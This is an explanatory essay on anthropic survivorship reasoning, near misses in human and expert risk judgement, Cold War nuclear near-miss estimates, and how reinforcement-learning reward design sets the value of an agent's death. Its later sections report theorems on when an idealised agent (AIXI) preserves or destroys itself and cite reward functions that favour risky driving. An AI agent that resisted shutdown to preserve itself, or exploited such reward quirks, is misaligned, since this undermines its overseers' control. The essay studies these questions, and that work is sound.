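The view that survivors learn nothing from having survived causes trouble when they have to act. Suppose a robot must choose between two bridges that look the same, one that holds 99.9% of the time and one that holds only 0.1% of the time. It picks one at random and gets across. Tomorrow it must cross again, on either bridge. If it learned nothing from surviving, it should be indifferent between them. But a robot that plans to stay with its first choice has about a 50% chance of surviving both crossings, while one that plans to switch has about a 0.1% chance.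 This doesn't prove what the robot's probabilities should be, but if it chose its way of reasoning before the first crossing, it would choose to learn from surviving it.

A more serious challenge concerns the step from Barking Dog to The Martians, where the number of people begins to depend on chance. At this step, Thomas assumes that your confidence should match the known chance. For example, if a coin has a 30% chance of landing heads, you should be 30% confident of heads before you see the flip. Hardly anyone would deny this for ordinary coins, but it is unclear whether the rule applies here before or after you know who you are.

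If the coin decides how many people exist, learning who you are is evidence for the smaller population, just as learning that you were in room 1 was evidence for the outcome with one person. So if Jacob's confidence matched the coin's chance before he learned "I am Jacob", it can't match afterwards.

If people accept SSA and match their credences to the known chances before learning who they are, they end up expecting fewer people, and therefore a more dangerous world, than they would from the chances alone. This is a form of the *doomsday argument*. Those who accept SIA begin by favouring the larger population, so learning who they are brings them back to the known chances. Thomas instead matches credences to the chances once people know who they are, and doesn't worry much about someone with no idea who or where he is. Otherwise, he says, ordinary reasoning about coins would depend on how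 a flip might affect population size. He expects this to be controversial, and notes that the small literature on the anthropic shadow doesn't discuss such choices explicitly.

The last step, from Jill to Jack, is also disputed. Some subjective Bayesians, who allow people considerable freedom in their starting beliefs, would let Jack treat "I am Jack" and "I am Jill" as unequally likely in a way that depends on P. Thomas thinks this is irrational and that, even if it were permissible, it wouldn't reveal any relevant difference between Jack's position and Jill's.

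Suppose a world can last for at most two generations. The chance that it ends after the first is either 1/2 or 1/10, and you initially consider these equally likely. Then you learn you live in the second generation. SSA and SIA agree that your probability for the more dangerous hypothesis should fall from 50% to about 36%.

If the world can instead last for up to three generations, with the same risk after the second as after the first, the answer is still 36% under SIA. Under SSA it rises to 40%, because in a safer world you would have been more likely to find yourself in the third generation. This is the doomsday argument, which makes the world look somewhat more dangerous, but your survival is still evidence of safety.

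To keep the probability at 50%, you would have to suppose that there are so many planets that some have a second generation whatever the risk is, and that your reference class contains only second-generation observers. You would then have been certain to find yourself on a surviving planet, so your survival would not be evidence about the risk. With this kind of reference class and the same P on every planet, Jack would be right to multiply by 5.5.

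Vacuum decay is probably the best real candidate for this treatment, because its rate is presumably the same everywhere. But outside a toy model, it is hard to say who belongs in the reference class. It could be everyone living 4.5 billion years after their planet formed, or everyone living a certain time after their species learned to speak, and there seems to be no good reason to prefer either. A broader class brings back the evidence from survival, along with some version of the doomsday argument.

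Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, questions whether observers need a special theory. He argues that the same inferences apply to any set of things when we are unsure how they were selected, so people have mistaken a general problem about evidence for one about observers. His argument fits well with Thomas's use of a dog to stand in for extinction. But it leaves open how Jack was selected, which is what the views about reference classes disagree on.

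*A Pin and a Balloon* considers what follows if the shadow does hide some of the danger. It estimates that the effect would shorten Earth's habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100 in most plausible cases, still leaving at least millions of years. It treats "anthropic fragility" as the greater worry. This is the idea that a sterilising catastrophe may be long overdue, so that a small human action could trigger it, as a pin bursts an overfilled balloon. The main example is runaway global warming. If Thomas is right, our long survival is evidence that Earth is not this fragile, and the case for fragility would have to come from climate science.

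### This planet and other planets

Part of the disagreement disappears if we separate the danger on Earth from the danger on other planets. Ćirković (2007) introduced the eruption model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* to answer a question about other planets. Supporters of the "rare Earth" hypothesis argue that Earth's catastrophes were severe enough to clear the way for new species but not to end complex life. They think few planets have had such a history, so intelligent life must be rare. Ćirković replies that observers would find themselves on a planet with a suitable history however rare such planets are, so Earth's past is a poor guide to what is typical.

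Thomas's argument doesn't refute this. Suppose half of the bridges in a region have a 1% chance of collapse per crossing and the other half have a 5% chance. The owner sends 500 robots to each kind. After a hundred daily crossings, about 183 robots remain on the strong bridges and three on the weak ones. A survivor that knows how the bridges were divided can be 98% confident that its own bridge is strong. But if it assumes its bridge is typical, it will badly underestimate how many bridges are weak.

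Ćirković recommends looking at other planetary systems, which can show what is typical without relying on Earth's survival. The star Tau Ceti, for instance, seems to have about ten times as much comet and asteroid material as the outer solar system, so any Earth-like planet there may suffer far more impacts.

### Why survivors can be right on average and still too optimistic

Even for one planet, each side has a calculation that seems to settle the matter. Suppose each world has a fixed chance r of dying in each round, and r is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across worlds. A survivor who knows this, but doesn't know r for its own world, has a *uniform prior* on r.

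A world with death rate r lasts n rounds with probability (1 − r)^n. Averaged over all the rates, this is 1/(n + 1), so one world in n + 1 lasts n rounds. By the same formula, one in n + 2 lasts n + 1 rounds. The share of worlds alive after n rounds that also get through the next one is therefore (n + 1)/(n + 2), and the share that die is:

1 − (n + 1)/(n + 2) = 1/(n + 2)

After 20 rounds, a survivor should put its chance of dying in the next round at 1/22, or about 4.5%. This estimate is *calibrated*: deaths occur as often as survivors predict. Out of a million worlds, about 47,600 have a survivor after 20 rounds, and in about 2,160 of those (4.5%) the survivor dies in the next round, so survivors don't need to correct for the worlds where the agent died earlier.

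But among worlds where the true rate is 10%, about 12% last 20 rounds, and everyone in those surviving worlds estimates the danger at 4.5%, less than half the true rate. Someone who believes in the anthropic shadow could fairly say that all these survivors are too optimistic.

Survivors in safer worlds offset this error by overestimating the danger. Of the worlds with a 1% death rate, 82% last 20 rounds, and their inhabitants also estimate 4.5%, which is far too high. About 62% of all worlds that last 20 rounds are safer than their inhabitants think, and the other 38% are more dangerous. Although survivors underestimate the danger in worlds where it is 10%, the estimate is right on average across all worlds with 20 safe rounds. A survivor knows its record but not its death rate, so it has reason to use the estimate, though it could be in one of the more dangerous worlds.

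The calibration depends on the prior. If every world had a death rate of at least 10%, every survivor who estimated 4.5% would have underestimated it, and comparing their estimates wouldn't reveal the error. Thomas's conclusion is about long records, where the evidence eventually outweighs any reasonable prior. With a short record, or with events so rare that even a long record would probably contain none, the estimate still depends heavily on the prior.

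After the robot's hundred safe crossings, the uniform prior gives a 1/102 chance of collapse on the next one, just under 1%. That is about right on the 1% bridge and about five times too low on the 5% bridge. But the robot's temporal-difference learner doesn't use this estimate, and still moves towards a value of 10 instead of the 9.1 that a 1/102 chance of collapse would give. The robot can therefore accept everything Thomas says about survival and still have a learning rule that overstates how safe it is. Its owner might also have evidence for a more pessimistic prior, such as a failed inspection, in which case a hundred safe crossings should reassure her less.

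## Reading near misses as warnings and not as successes

On some of the robot's hundred safe crossings, the bridge may have sagged or dropped a plank into the river, but the robot still delivered its parcel and received its reward of 1. These crossings were near misses, meaning that they could have ended in disaster and did not, partly by chance. An engineer might close the bridge after a near miss, but the robot's temporal-difference learner would raise its estimate by as much as it does after an uneventful crossing.

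### How a narrow escape acts as a reward

A cliff edge is a simpler example than the bridge. Suppose an agent has to walk along the edge to make a delivery, and it falls half the time. It reaches a state worth 10 if it gets to the far side and a terminal state worth 0 if it falls. The walk itself earns no reward, and the discount factor is 1 to keep the arithmetic short. The correct value of standing at the edge is therefore 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

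If the agent starts with the correct estimate of 5 and gets across, the prediction error is 0 + 10 − 5 = +5. If it falls, the error is 0 + 0 − 5 = −5. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the errors cancel on average. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate of a learner that updates on both outcomes usually stays within a point or two of 5.

The agent received no reward for getting across, but the error of +5 raises its estimate just as an unexpected bonus of 5 would. The escape is therefore an *implicit reward*, which is anything that strengthens a behaviour as a reward would but is not part of the reward signal. (The length of recorded episodes can be another.) A learner needs the +5 to offset the −5 from the falls, so the +5 is a problem only when the falls are missing, as on the bridge.

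An agent that learns only when it survives moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards 10 on every crossing. After n crossings the estimate is:

V = 10 − 5 × 0.9ⁿ

If 1,024 such agents set out, their numbers should halve with each crossing while the survivors' estimate climbs.

| Crossings | Agents left of 1,024 | Survivors' estimate | Correct value | Error from the next escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
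| 0 | 1,024 | 5.00 | 5 | +5.00 |
| 1 | 512 | 5.50 | 5 | +4.50 |
| 2 | 256 | 5.95 | 5 | +4.05 |
| 5 | 32 | 7.05 | 5 | +2.95 |
| 10 | 1 | 8.26 | 5 | +1.74 |

The last agent has come through something that kills 1,023 out of 1,024, and it now values the edge at about 8.3.

That can change what the agent does. Suppose a longer path leads to the same delivery without any danger, and is worth 7 because the extra walking uses battery charge worth 3. An agent with correct estimates takes the path. Then a rockfall blocks the path for five days, and the agent has to use the edge. By the time someone clears the rocks, about 31 of every 32 agents are dead. The survivor values the edge at 7.05 and the path at 7, so it keeps using the edge. Each further escape raises its estimate for the edge, while its estimate for the path stays at 7.

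If the learner starts with accurate estimates, the boost is also largest for the worst risks. When the agent gets across with probability s, the correct value of the edge is 10s, and an escape gives an error of 10(1 − s). That is 0.1 when the agent survives 99% of the time and 9 when it survives only 10% of the time. A fall gives an error of −10s, so the average error is s × 10(1 − s) − (1 − s) × 10s = 0 for any s. The falls would therefore offset the boost on average if the learner survived to record them.

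The agent would make the same mistake even if it could recognise a near miss. Suppose it treats slipping as a separate state, and that half of all slips are fatal and the rest lead to a state worth 10, so the correct value of slipping is 5. The agent learns only from the slips it survives, so its estimate climbs towards 10, just as its estimate for the edge did. To treat a slip as a warning, it would have to know how often slips are fatal, which it can't learn from its own memory.

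### When an escape should be reassuring

It would be wrong to conclude that an agent should never think better of the edge after surviving it. Suppose it doesn't know the danger, and considers it equally likely that the edge kills half the time or one time in ten. The edge is worth 5 in one case and 9 in the other, so the agent starts with a value of 7. Ten safe crossings have a probability of 1/1,024 on the deadlier edge and about 35% on the milder one, which favours the milder edge by 357 to 1. An agent that updates by Bayes' theorem will then be 99.7% confident that the edge is the milder one and will value it at about 9. (This counts survival as evidence, which is the point in dispute over the anthropic shadow.)

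The Bayesian agent's value is higher than the temporal-difference learner's 8.3, so a high estimate isn't necessarily a mistake. Whether it is depends on what the agent knew beforehand. If the Bayesian agent had known from the start that the edge kills half the time, its value would have stayed at 5 after ten escapes, just as ten heads in a row don't change the odds of a coin you know to be fair. The temporal-difference learner stores only one number and can't store this knowledge separately, so ten escapes move that number from 5 to 8.3 whether or not anybody knew the danger.

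The Bayesian agent can learn more from near misses, because the chance of dying on a crossing is the chance of slipping multiplied by the chance that a slip is fatal. Surviving a slip is evidence that slips are common, which raises the agent's estimate of the danger, but also that they are seldom fatal, which lowers it.

Whether surviving a slip raises or lowers the agent's estimate of the danger depends on what it already knows. Suppose it has a uniform prior on any rate it doesn't know. Its estimate of that rate starts at 1/2, then moves to 2/3 if the event happens on the first trial and to 1/3 if it doesn't. After surviving one slip, an agent that knew neither rate puts the chance of slipping at 2/3 and the chance that a slip is fatal at 1/3, so its estimated chance of dying on the next crossing is 2/9, or about 22%. The table gives this estimate for agents with different knowledge.

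| What the agent knows beforehand | Before any crossing | After a quiet crossing | After surviving a slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rate | 25% | 17% | 22% |
| Half of all slips are fatal | 25% | 17% | 33% |
| It slips on half of all crossings | 25% | 25% | 17% |

A safety inspector is often like the agent that knows what fraction of slips are fatal. She has seen accident reports from many sites, so from another slip she learns mainly that people are slipping at this one. A worker who slips every week and has never heard of anyone dying is closer to the agent in the bottom row, and he has some reason to be reassured by each slip he survives. The inspector and the worker can therefore disagree about the same slip even when both reason correctly.

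An agent that knows neither rate should be less worried after surviving a slip than it was before it set out, but more worried than if it had crossed without a slip. So when two people disagree about whether a near miss is good or bad news, one may be comparing it with the agent's position before the crossing and the other with a crossing without a slip.

### What people do with near misses

Unlike the agents on the cliff, people can read about disasters that happened to somebody else, but they don't always make good use of this advantage. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) had students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rate a project manager. The manager's decisions led to a successful mission in one version, a near miss in another and a failure in a third. Participants gave similar ratings for the success and the near miss, and significantly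 different ones for the failure.

If only luck separated the near miss from the failure, the manager got credit for being lucky. A good rating could also act as an implicit reward, encouraging the manager to do the same again. Dillon and Tinsley describe this as a missed chance for both the manager and the organisation to learn. Tinsley has since written that dysfunctional leadership is sometimes to blame when organisations fail to learn from near misses, but that more basic psychological factors also contribute.

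People have little at stake when they rate somebody else's decision, so Dillon and Tinsley also tested whether near misses affect what people choose for themselves. In one experiment, they showed everybody the same data on failures and gave one group an extra paragraph about near misses. Their materials also include a task in which students entered daily operations on a screen, where they could consult estimates of wheel damage and had payoffs at stake. People who had the near-miss information felt less at risk and chose the riskier option more often.

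These people might have been reasoning like the worker who slips every week. If the failure data left them unsure of the danger, past escapes could be a good reason to lower their estimate of it. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation, but their analysis suggests it is incomplete. People's sense of the risk fell, but they did not necessarily assign a lower probability to failure. The researchers speculate that the sense of risk comes from association and the probability from following rules.

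The temporal-difference learner on the cliff behaves similarly, since its value for the edge rises even though no probability has changed. But the learner goes wrong because the falls are missing from its data, whereas the people in the experiment had the failure data in front of them. Adding the missing falls would correct the learner, but seeing the failures might not be enough to correct a person.

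Near misses seem to mislead experts too. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) argues that a near miss can wrongly lower people's perception of a hazard. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, the researchers compared the flood insurance chosen by people who had and hadn't had a near miss with flood damage. Those who had bought less insurance, and some bought none, even though they were given information that indicated a high risk. This was true of specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters as well as the general public. The researchers found the same pattern when they asked about evacuating from a hurricane.

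The effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, distinguish a disaster that did not occur from one that almost happened. For example, a row of trees might stop a mudslide just short of a house. You could accurately say that the house came through undamaged, or that the mud would have buried it if the trees had stood a little further apart.

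Tinsley and colleagues found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger the next time and take fewer precautions. Recognising that the disaster almost happened counters this effect and encourages precautions. The pattern held among groups with different amounts of real expertise, and for decisions about evacuating a household before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

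In *Close encounters*, Dillon distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which make the system look robust, from "vulnerable" ones, which make it look fragile. She reports that people who know of a vulnerable near miss are more likely to take precautions than people who know of a resilient one. This comparison doesn't show whether they are more careful than people who have heard of no near miss. A frightening account of an escape may only cancel the reassurance that the escape would otherwise have given.

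She also thinks that near misses affect people by changing how dangerous an event seems or how bad they expect its consequences to be, while their estimate of its likelihood stays much the same. This fits the earlier finding about felt risk and suggests that repeating the official probability of a flood will have little effect on someone whose house has just escaped one.

Evidence from real storms is more mixed. Dillon discusses a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of evacuations in South Carolina during two hurricanes in 1996. Hurricane Bertha missed the state and struck North Carolina, so many people had evacuated unnecessarily. Dow and Cutter found that this played only a minor role in how people responded to Hurricane Fran later that year. However, after Hurricane Dorian threatened Florida in 2019 but did not make landfall there, coastal residents reported less worry about flooding,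 though their worry would probably have fallen anyway once the storm had gone.

Choosing the more alarming description still doesn't tell people how worried to be. Some insurers try to work this out by estimating what a past event that did little damage would have cost if it had gone differently, for instance if a storm had followed another track. This gives them a range of outcomes to learn from instead of one lucky one. An agent that knew the odds on the cliff edge could do the same after a safe crossing. It would update towards the average outcome, 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and its estimate would not change.

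### Near misses in gambling

Gamblers use "near miss" for a loss that looks like a win, such as two cherries and a lemon on a slot machine. On the cliff, it means a success that came close to disaster. People easily confuse the two because both can encourage them to carry on.

Prediction errors don't explain the gambler's case so easily. Suppose a bet costs 1 and the player correctly expects to lose 0.1 on average. Two cherries and a lemon pay nothing, so the error is −1 − (−0.1) = −0.9, the same as for three different fruits. A learner whose only reward was money would respond to both in the same way. Near wins can feel unpleasant and still make people want to keep playing, so something besides the payout must be affecting them.

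In *The impact of near-miss events on betting behavior*, Sundali, Safford and Croson (2012) found that after a number had nearly won at casino roulette, some players became less likely to bet on it and others became more likely. Neither group had a good reason to change, because one spin of a fair wheel doesn't affect the next. A sagging bridge is different, because the weakness that made it sag could later make it collapse. A gambler also survives his losses and can count them, so his records can be complete.

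### Ten incidents and no nuclear war

Near misses matter most as evidence when the disaster has never happened. Many Cold War incidents might have started a nuclear war. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Vasily Arkhipov refused to agree to the launch of a nuclear torpedo from a Soviet submarine. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, decided that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Someone reading about these events one at a time could easily think that each had a 25% chance of ending in war.

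Suppose there were ten such incidents, independent of each other. If each had a 25% chance of escalating, the probability that all ten would pass without a war is 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%. If each had a 1% chance, it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The ratio between the two is:

(0.99 / 0.75)¹⁰ = 1.32¹⁰ ≈ 16

The absence of a war therefore favours 1% over 25% by 16 to 1. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should now be 94% confident in the lower figure. Someone who was 95% sure of the higher figure should still be about 54% sure of it, so ten incidents without a war aren't enough to outweigh very strong evidence about the incidents themselves.

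This suggests that 25% was too high, but not that the Cold War was safe. Ten incidents at 1% each still add up to nearly a 10% chance of nuclear war. The record also gives little reason to prefer one of the lower figures over another. At 5% each, all ten incidents would pass without war about 60% of the time, so the evidence favours 1% over 5% by only 1.5 to 1.

The ratio of 16 to 1 depends on treating survival as evidence, which believers in the anthropic shadow might dispute. But a nuclear war would probably have left people to record it. If the chance of its leaving anyone were even, somebody who took their own survival for granted would still get a ratio of about 9 to 1.

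A more practical problem is that the incidents may not have been independent. Suppose there was a 75% chance that the leaders and officers on both sides were cautious enough to stop every incident, and a 25% chance that they would have let any of them escalate. Then the first incident had a 25% chance of escalating, and there was a 75% chance that all ten would pass safely. But the first escape would have shown that the people in charge were cautious, so 25% would have been too high for the second. A high estimate is therefore easier to defend for one incident than for each of ten in a row.

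We can also learn more from the details of an incident than from its outcome. In 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs. By one account, only a single switch kept one of them from exploding. Engineers can test a thousand switches of the same type to find out how often they fail. They can't test Arkhipov's decision this way, so any estimate of the risk in his incident has to rely much more on judgement and on what happened in similar incidents.

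### How many near misses make an accident

Alexey Turchin, who writes about global catastrophic risks, has tried to get the missing number from other fields. Industrial safety researchers count both accidents and near misses, so they can estimate how many near misses occur per accident. Some estimate 50 to 100, while others have found 300, 600 or 3,000, partly because they study different industries and define near misses differently.

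Turchin uses a ratio of one catastrophe per 100 near misses. He counts several dozen nuclear near misses during the Cold War, along with epidemics that could have been far worse, and puts the current rate at about one near miss a year. He concludes that a global catastrophe could happen within 50 to 100 years if safety doesn't improve. At those rates, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 39% in 50 years and 63% in 100.

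Turchin picks a ratio near the dangerous end because the fields where near misses are most likely to turn into disasters will contribute most of the total risk. That would be reasonable if he were adding up many fields, but one critic objected that he has only two, nuclear and biological, and no reason to expect either to be at the dangerous end. Turchin replied that if one field had a ratio of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 3,000, the average would still be about 1 in 200. But he assumes here that one of the two is at 1 in 100, which is what the critic questioned.

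The critic also showed how much the estimate depends on its assumptions. The world spent about 44 of the 70 years before the exchange in a cold war, equivalent to 63 years per century. If there is one near miss in each of those years, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to nuclear catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is about 47% per century. If there is one near miss every ten such years, each with a 1 in 3,000 chance, it is about 0.2%. An estimate that can vary by a factor of more than 200 isn't much help in deciding how much to spend on prevention.

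The Cold War record is a weak test of the ratio. If there were 36 near misses and each had a 1 in 100 chance of becoming a war, the chance of no war was about 70%, so the ratio fits what happened. At 8% each, the chance of no war would have been only 5%, which makes rates that high hard to believe. At 1 in 3,000 each, it would have been 99%, so the record barely distinguishes 1 in 100 from 1 in 3,000.

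Turchin suspects that, because of secrecy, the public knows of only about one in ten nuclear near misses, which would mean there were 360 rather than 36. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of escalating to nuclear war, the chance of getting through all of them was about 2.7%. He has argued from figures like these that nuclear war was very likely and that we live in an improbable world where it didn't happen. The more natural conclusion is that 1 in 100 is too high. If the chance were 1 in 3,000, we would have had an 89% chance of avoiding war, so the fact that we did avoid it favours 1 in 3,000 over 1 in 100 by about 33 to 1. Hidden near misses are alarming if we are sure how often near misses escalate, but if we aren't, they are also some reason to think that escalation is less likely.

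A lower chance of war per near miss doesn't make the danger negligible if there are more near misses. If there were 360 near misses in 44 years, that is about eight a year. At that rate, if each had a 1 in 3,000 chance of leading to war, the chance of at least one war in a century would be roughly 23%.

What counts as a near miss also matters. Turchin's ratio is meant for cases where someone broke the safety rules and someone took emergency measures in time. He treats miraculous escapes separately, such as when a gun fires and the bullet sticks in the barrel, because disaster was much more likely in those cases. In American nuclear power, the term has no numerical definition, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”*. People use it when something inside a plant, such as damaged equipment or human error, raises the risk to the reactor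 core enough for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to send an inspection team. If the commission lowered its threshold and sent twice as many teams, the number of near misses per accident would double without any change in reactor safety. A ratio from one industry is therefore of little use in another unless both count the same sort of event.

The number of reports can even fall as the danger rises. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes a study by Peter Madsen, a business professor who examined problems during two decades of unmanned NASA flights. People were less likely to report near misses when NASA's safety climate was poor. Reporting improved when the agency emphasised safety over its other goals and stressed the importance of the project. A manager who receives fewer near-miss reports should therefore check whether near misses have become rarer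 or people are just not reporting them.

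## Deciding what death is worth to the agent

Suppose the owner recovers the missing records, so her robots can learn from falls as well as from safe crossings. She must still assign a value to a fall. Designers usually choose zero, as they do for any terminal state. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trains simulated characters to copy recorded movements, discourages falling this way. An episode ends when the character's torso or another forbidden body part touches the ground, and the character receives no reward for the remaining time.

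Falling lowers the character's total reward if it would have earned positive reward overall in the remaining time, and raises it if that reward would have been negative.

### Subtracting 2 from every reward

In the earlier choice between a safe and a risky action, safe play was worth 20 and risky play 12.4. Now subtract 2 from every reward the agent receives while alive, and leave death at zero. The safe action gives −1, and the risky action gives 0 if the agent survives:

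Safe play: V = −1 + 0.95V, so V = −1/0.05 = −20

Risky play: V = 0.9 × (0 + 0.95V) + 0.1 × 0, so V = 0

The agent now prefers the risky action, although it is exactly as deadly as before and still pays 1 more than the safe one.

The reason is that a constant counts once for every reward the agent lives to collect. If an episode contains T rewards, adding c to each of them changes the return by:

c(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)) = c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

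With γ = 0.95, adding c = −2 to every reward lowers the return by 2 in an episode with one reward, by about 16 in an episode with ten, and by 40 in an episode that never ends. So if the agent's actions affect how long the episode lasts, a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) claims that a constant shift doesn't affect the optimal policy, which is right if every episode has the same length, because every return then changes by the same amount.

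The average change over a policy's possible outcomes is c/(1 − γ) times the policy's survival mass. Survival mass is 100% for safe play and about 31% for risky play, so subtracting 2 lowers the average return by 40 for safe play and by 12.4 for risky play.

| Added to every reward while alive | Safe play | Risky play | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 40 | 18.6 | Safe |
| 0 | 20 | 12.4 | Safe |
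| −0.55 | 9 | 9 | Equal |
| −1 | 0 | 6.2 | Risky |
| −2 | −20 | 0 | Risky |

The ranking changes at −0.55, when both actions still give a surviving agent a positive reward. A designer who checks only that no reward is negative could therefore miss the problem. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number doesn't change the ranking. Doubling them, for example, doubles the value of both actions, because the value of death stays at zero.

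The same reversal would occur if the original rewards were unchanged and a dead agent received a reward of 2 per round forever. Death would then be worth 2/0.05 = 40, and so would risky play. The learner with no deaths in its data also produced an estimate of 40, because nothing in that data ended the rewards of 2. To shift rewards without changing the ranking, the designer has to shift the dead agent's reward as well.

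A learned reward can contain an arbitrary constant, even though few designers would subtract 2 from every reward on purpose. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a method that infers rewards from people's choices between pieces of behaviour. Adding a constant to the inferred rewards doesn't change how well they fit those choices, but it can change whether ending the episode is desirable. One remedy in the paper is to continue every finished episode with endless steps of reward 0, so that the other rewards are measured relative to 0.

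### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter found the same reversal in a much more general agent in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The agent, AIXI, is an idealised reinforcement learner that Hutter introduced in 2000. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce and initially gives simpler ones more weight. It then adjusts the weights by how well each environment predicted what it has seen, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but its definition is exact enough to prove theorems about.

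Some of these programs stop producing output partway. Because no algorithm can identify them all in advance, AIXI must use *semimeasures*, which are like probability distributions except that their probabilities may sum to less than 1. For example, a semimeasure might assign probability 0.9 to "reward of 2" after the risky action and 0 to everything else.

Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the chance that the agent dies. An agent in this framework is a rule that takes a history ending in an observation and returns an action. If the next observation never comes, the rule has no input, so the agent never acts again.

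They then construct a second environment with an explicit death state, which assigns the missing 0.1 probability to a special observation that repeats forever with a reward of 0. Every policy has the same value in both environments, because the branch where the agent is dead adds nothing to the sum in either. AIXI therefore behaves as though death were worth zero, even though nobody specified that value.

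Their theorems about self-preservation concern an agent that already knows its environment. They assume that rewards are bounded and that at least one available action has a nonzero value. An action that is certain to kill the agent immediately has a value of exactly 0. If rewards are never negative, the agent won't take such an action, because the best alternative has a higher value. If rewards are all negative, it will take one whenever it can, because every alternative has a lower value. Moving the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 can therefore turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one.

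The first theorem doesn't make the agent cautious about death that is less than certain. If the risky action in the original example gave a reward of 4 instead of 2, risky play would be worth 24.8, and the agent would choose it over safe play despite a 10% chance of dying every round.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest giving an agent negative rewards as a safety measure. Once the agent became capable enough to destroy itself, it would have a reason to do so instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and that designing a reasonably safe way for it to destroy itself would be a significant challenge.

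Whether the missing probability should count as death is also debatable. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, say they know of no strong argument that it tends to match the agent's chance of dying. A program may stop producing output only because it has no more predictions to make. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, and study an agent that assumes the worst possible outcome.

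If the lowest possible reward is 0, ignorance and death have the same value, because the worst continuation gives 0 forever. They differ in an example where the lowest reward is 1. Action 1 always gives 1, while action 2 gives 2 with probability 1/2 and leaves a gap of 1/2. The first step has weight 1/2, and each later step counts half as much as the one before. If the gap is death, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. If the gap is ignorance, the worst continuation gives 1 per step, which raises the value of always taking action 2 to 4/3, so the agent should choose action 2.

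Even if the gap is death, an agent's value depends on how value is defined. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) compares two definitions that give different values only for semimeasures. Under one, a history that ends in death contributes nothing, so an agent that dies after two steps gets no credit for the rewards it had already earned. Risky play in the original example would then be worth 0 instead of 12.4, because no agent that plays it forever survives.

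### Why AIXI becomes surer that it will survive

AIXI has to learn about its environment by staying alive. For any risky environment, Martin and colleagues define a safe twin by removing the chance of death and scaling up the other probabilities until they sum to 1. They assume AIXI considers both the true, risky environment and its safe twin possible. They prove that the odds AIXI gives the risky environment over the safe one never rise while it lives, and fall whenever it survives a step that could have killed it.

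Suppose the risky environment kills the agent with a 10% chance per step, and the agent starts out thinking the risky and safe environments are equally likely. Each step it survives multiplies the odds that it is in the risky environment by 0.9. Its belief in the risky environment falls from 50% to about 26% after ten steps and 0.5% after fifty. Martin and colleagues also prove that, if the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying goes to zero in the long run, however dangerous that environment is.

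This is called an observation selection effect, because only the agent's death could be evidence for the risky environment over its twin, and the agent can't learn from its death. But each update is ordinary Bayesian learning, provided survival counts as evidence. If the two environments really are equally common, the agent's estimate is right on average, like that of the earlier survivors of 20 safe rounds.

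The agent's belief that it is in the risky environment falls predictably only if we count just the cases where it survives. Before the first step, that belief is 50%, and the agent has a 95% chance of surviving the step. If it survives, the belief falls to 47.4%. If it dies, the belief would rise to 100%, supposing a dead agent could update. The average over both outcomes is 0.95 × 47.4% + 0.05 × 100% = 50%, the same as the starting belief.

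So AIXI doesn't make the same mistake as the temporal-difference learner on the cliff, whose estimate rose even if everyone knew the danger. Strong prior evidence of danger would make AIXI slower to believe it was safe. If it began with odds of a million to one in favour of the risky environment, it would need about 131 safe steps to consider the two environments equally likely, and only about one agent in a million would survive that long in the risky one. An agent that survives there for long may still take risks it would refuse if it knew the truth.

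AIXI becomes confident only about the effects of actions it takes. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent that can always choose between a harmless action and jumping off a cliff. The agent never jumps, so its experience fits equally well with an environment where jumping is deadly and one where it is safe. It learns that it will live for ever, but still believes that a jump might kill it.

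### Choosing a penalty

A designer can give the agent an explicit penalty for dying instead of leaving the value of death at zero. Suppose the bridge robot receives a penalty C if it falls, and staying at home is worth 0. If the bridge has a chance p of collapse, crossing every day is worth more than staying at home when (1 − p) − pC is positive, or p is less than 1/(1 + C). With a penalty of 49, the robot should accept risks below 2% per crossing, so it will use the 1% bridge and refuse the 5% bridge. With a penalty of 10 it would use both bridges, and with a penalty of 200 it would stay at home.

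This lets you work out how much danger an existing reward function tolerates. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) calculates, for nine published reward functions, how rarely a car would have to crash for driving to score better than not driving. For instance, if a car gains 1 per kilometre and loses 1,000 for a crash, driving scores better when the car crashes less than once per 1,000 kilometres. Seven of the nine functions gave a higher score to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that stayed parked.

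None of the nine required a car to be safer than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. The strictest would have approved of a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for such drivers. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

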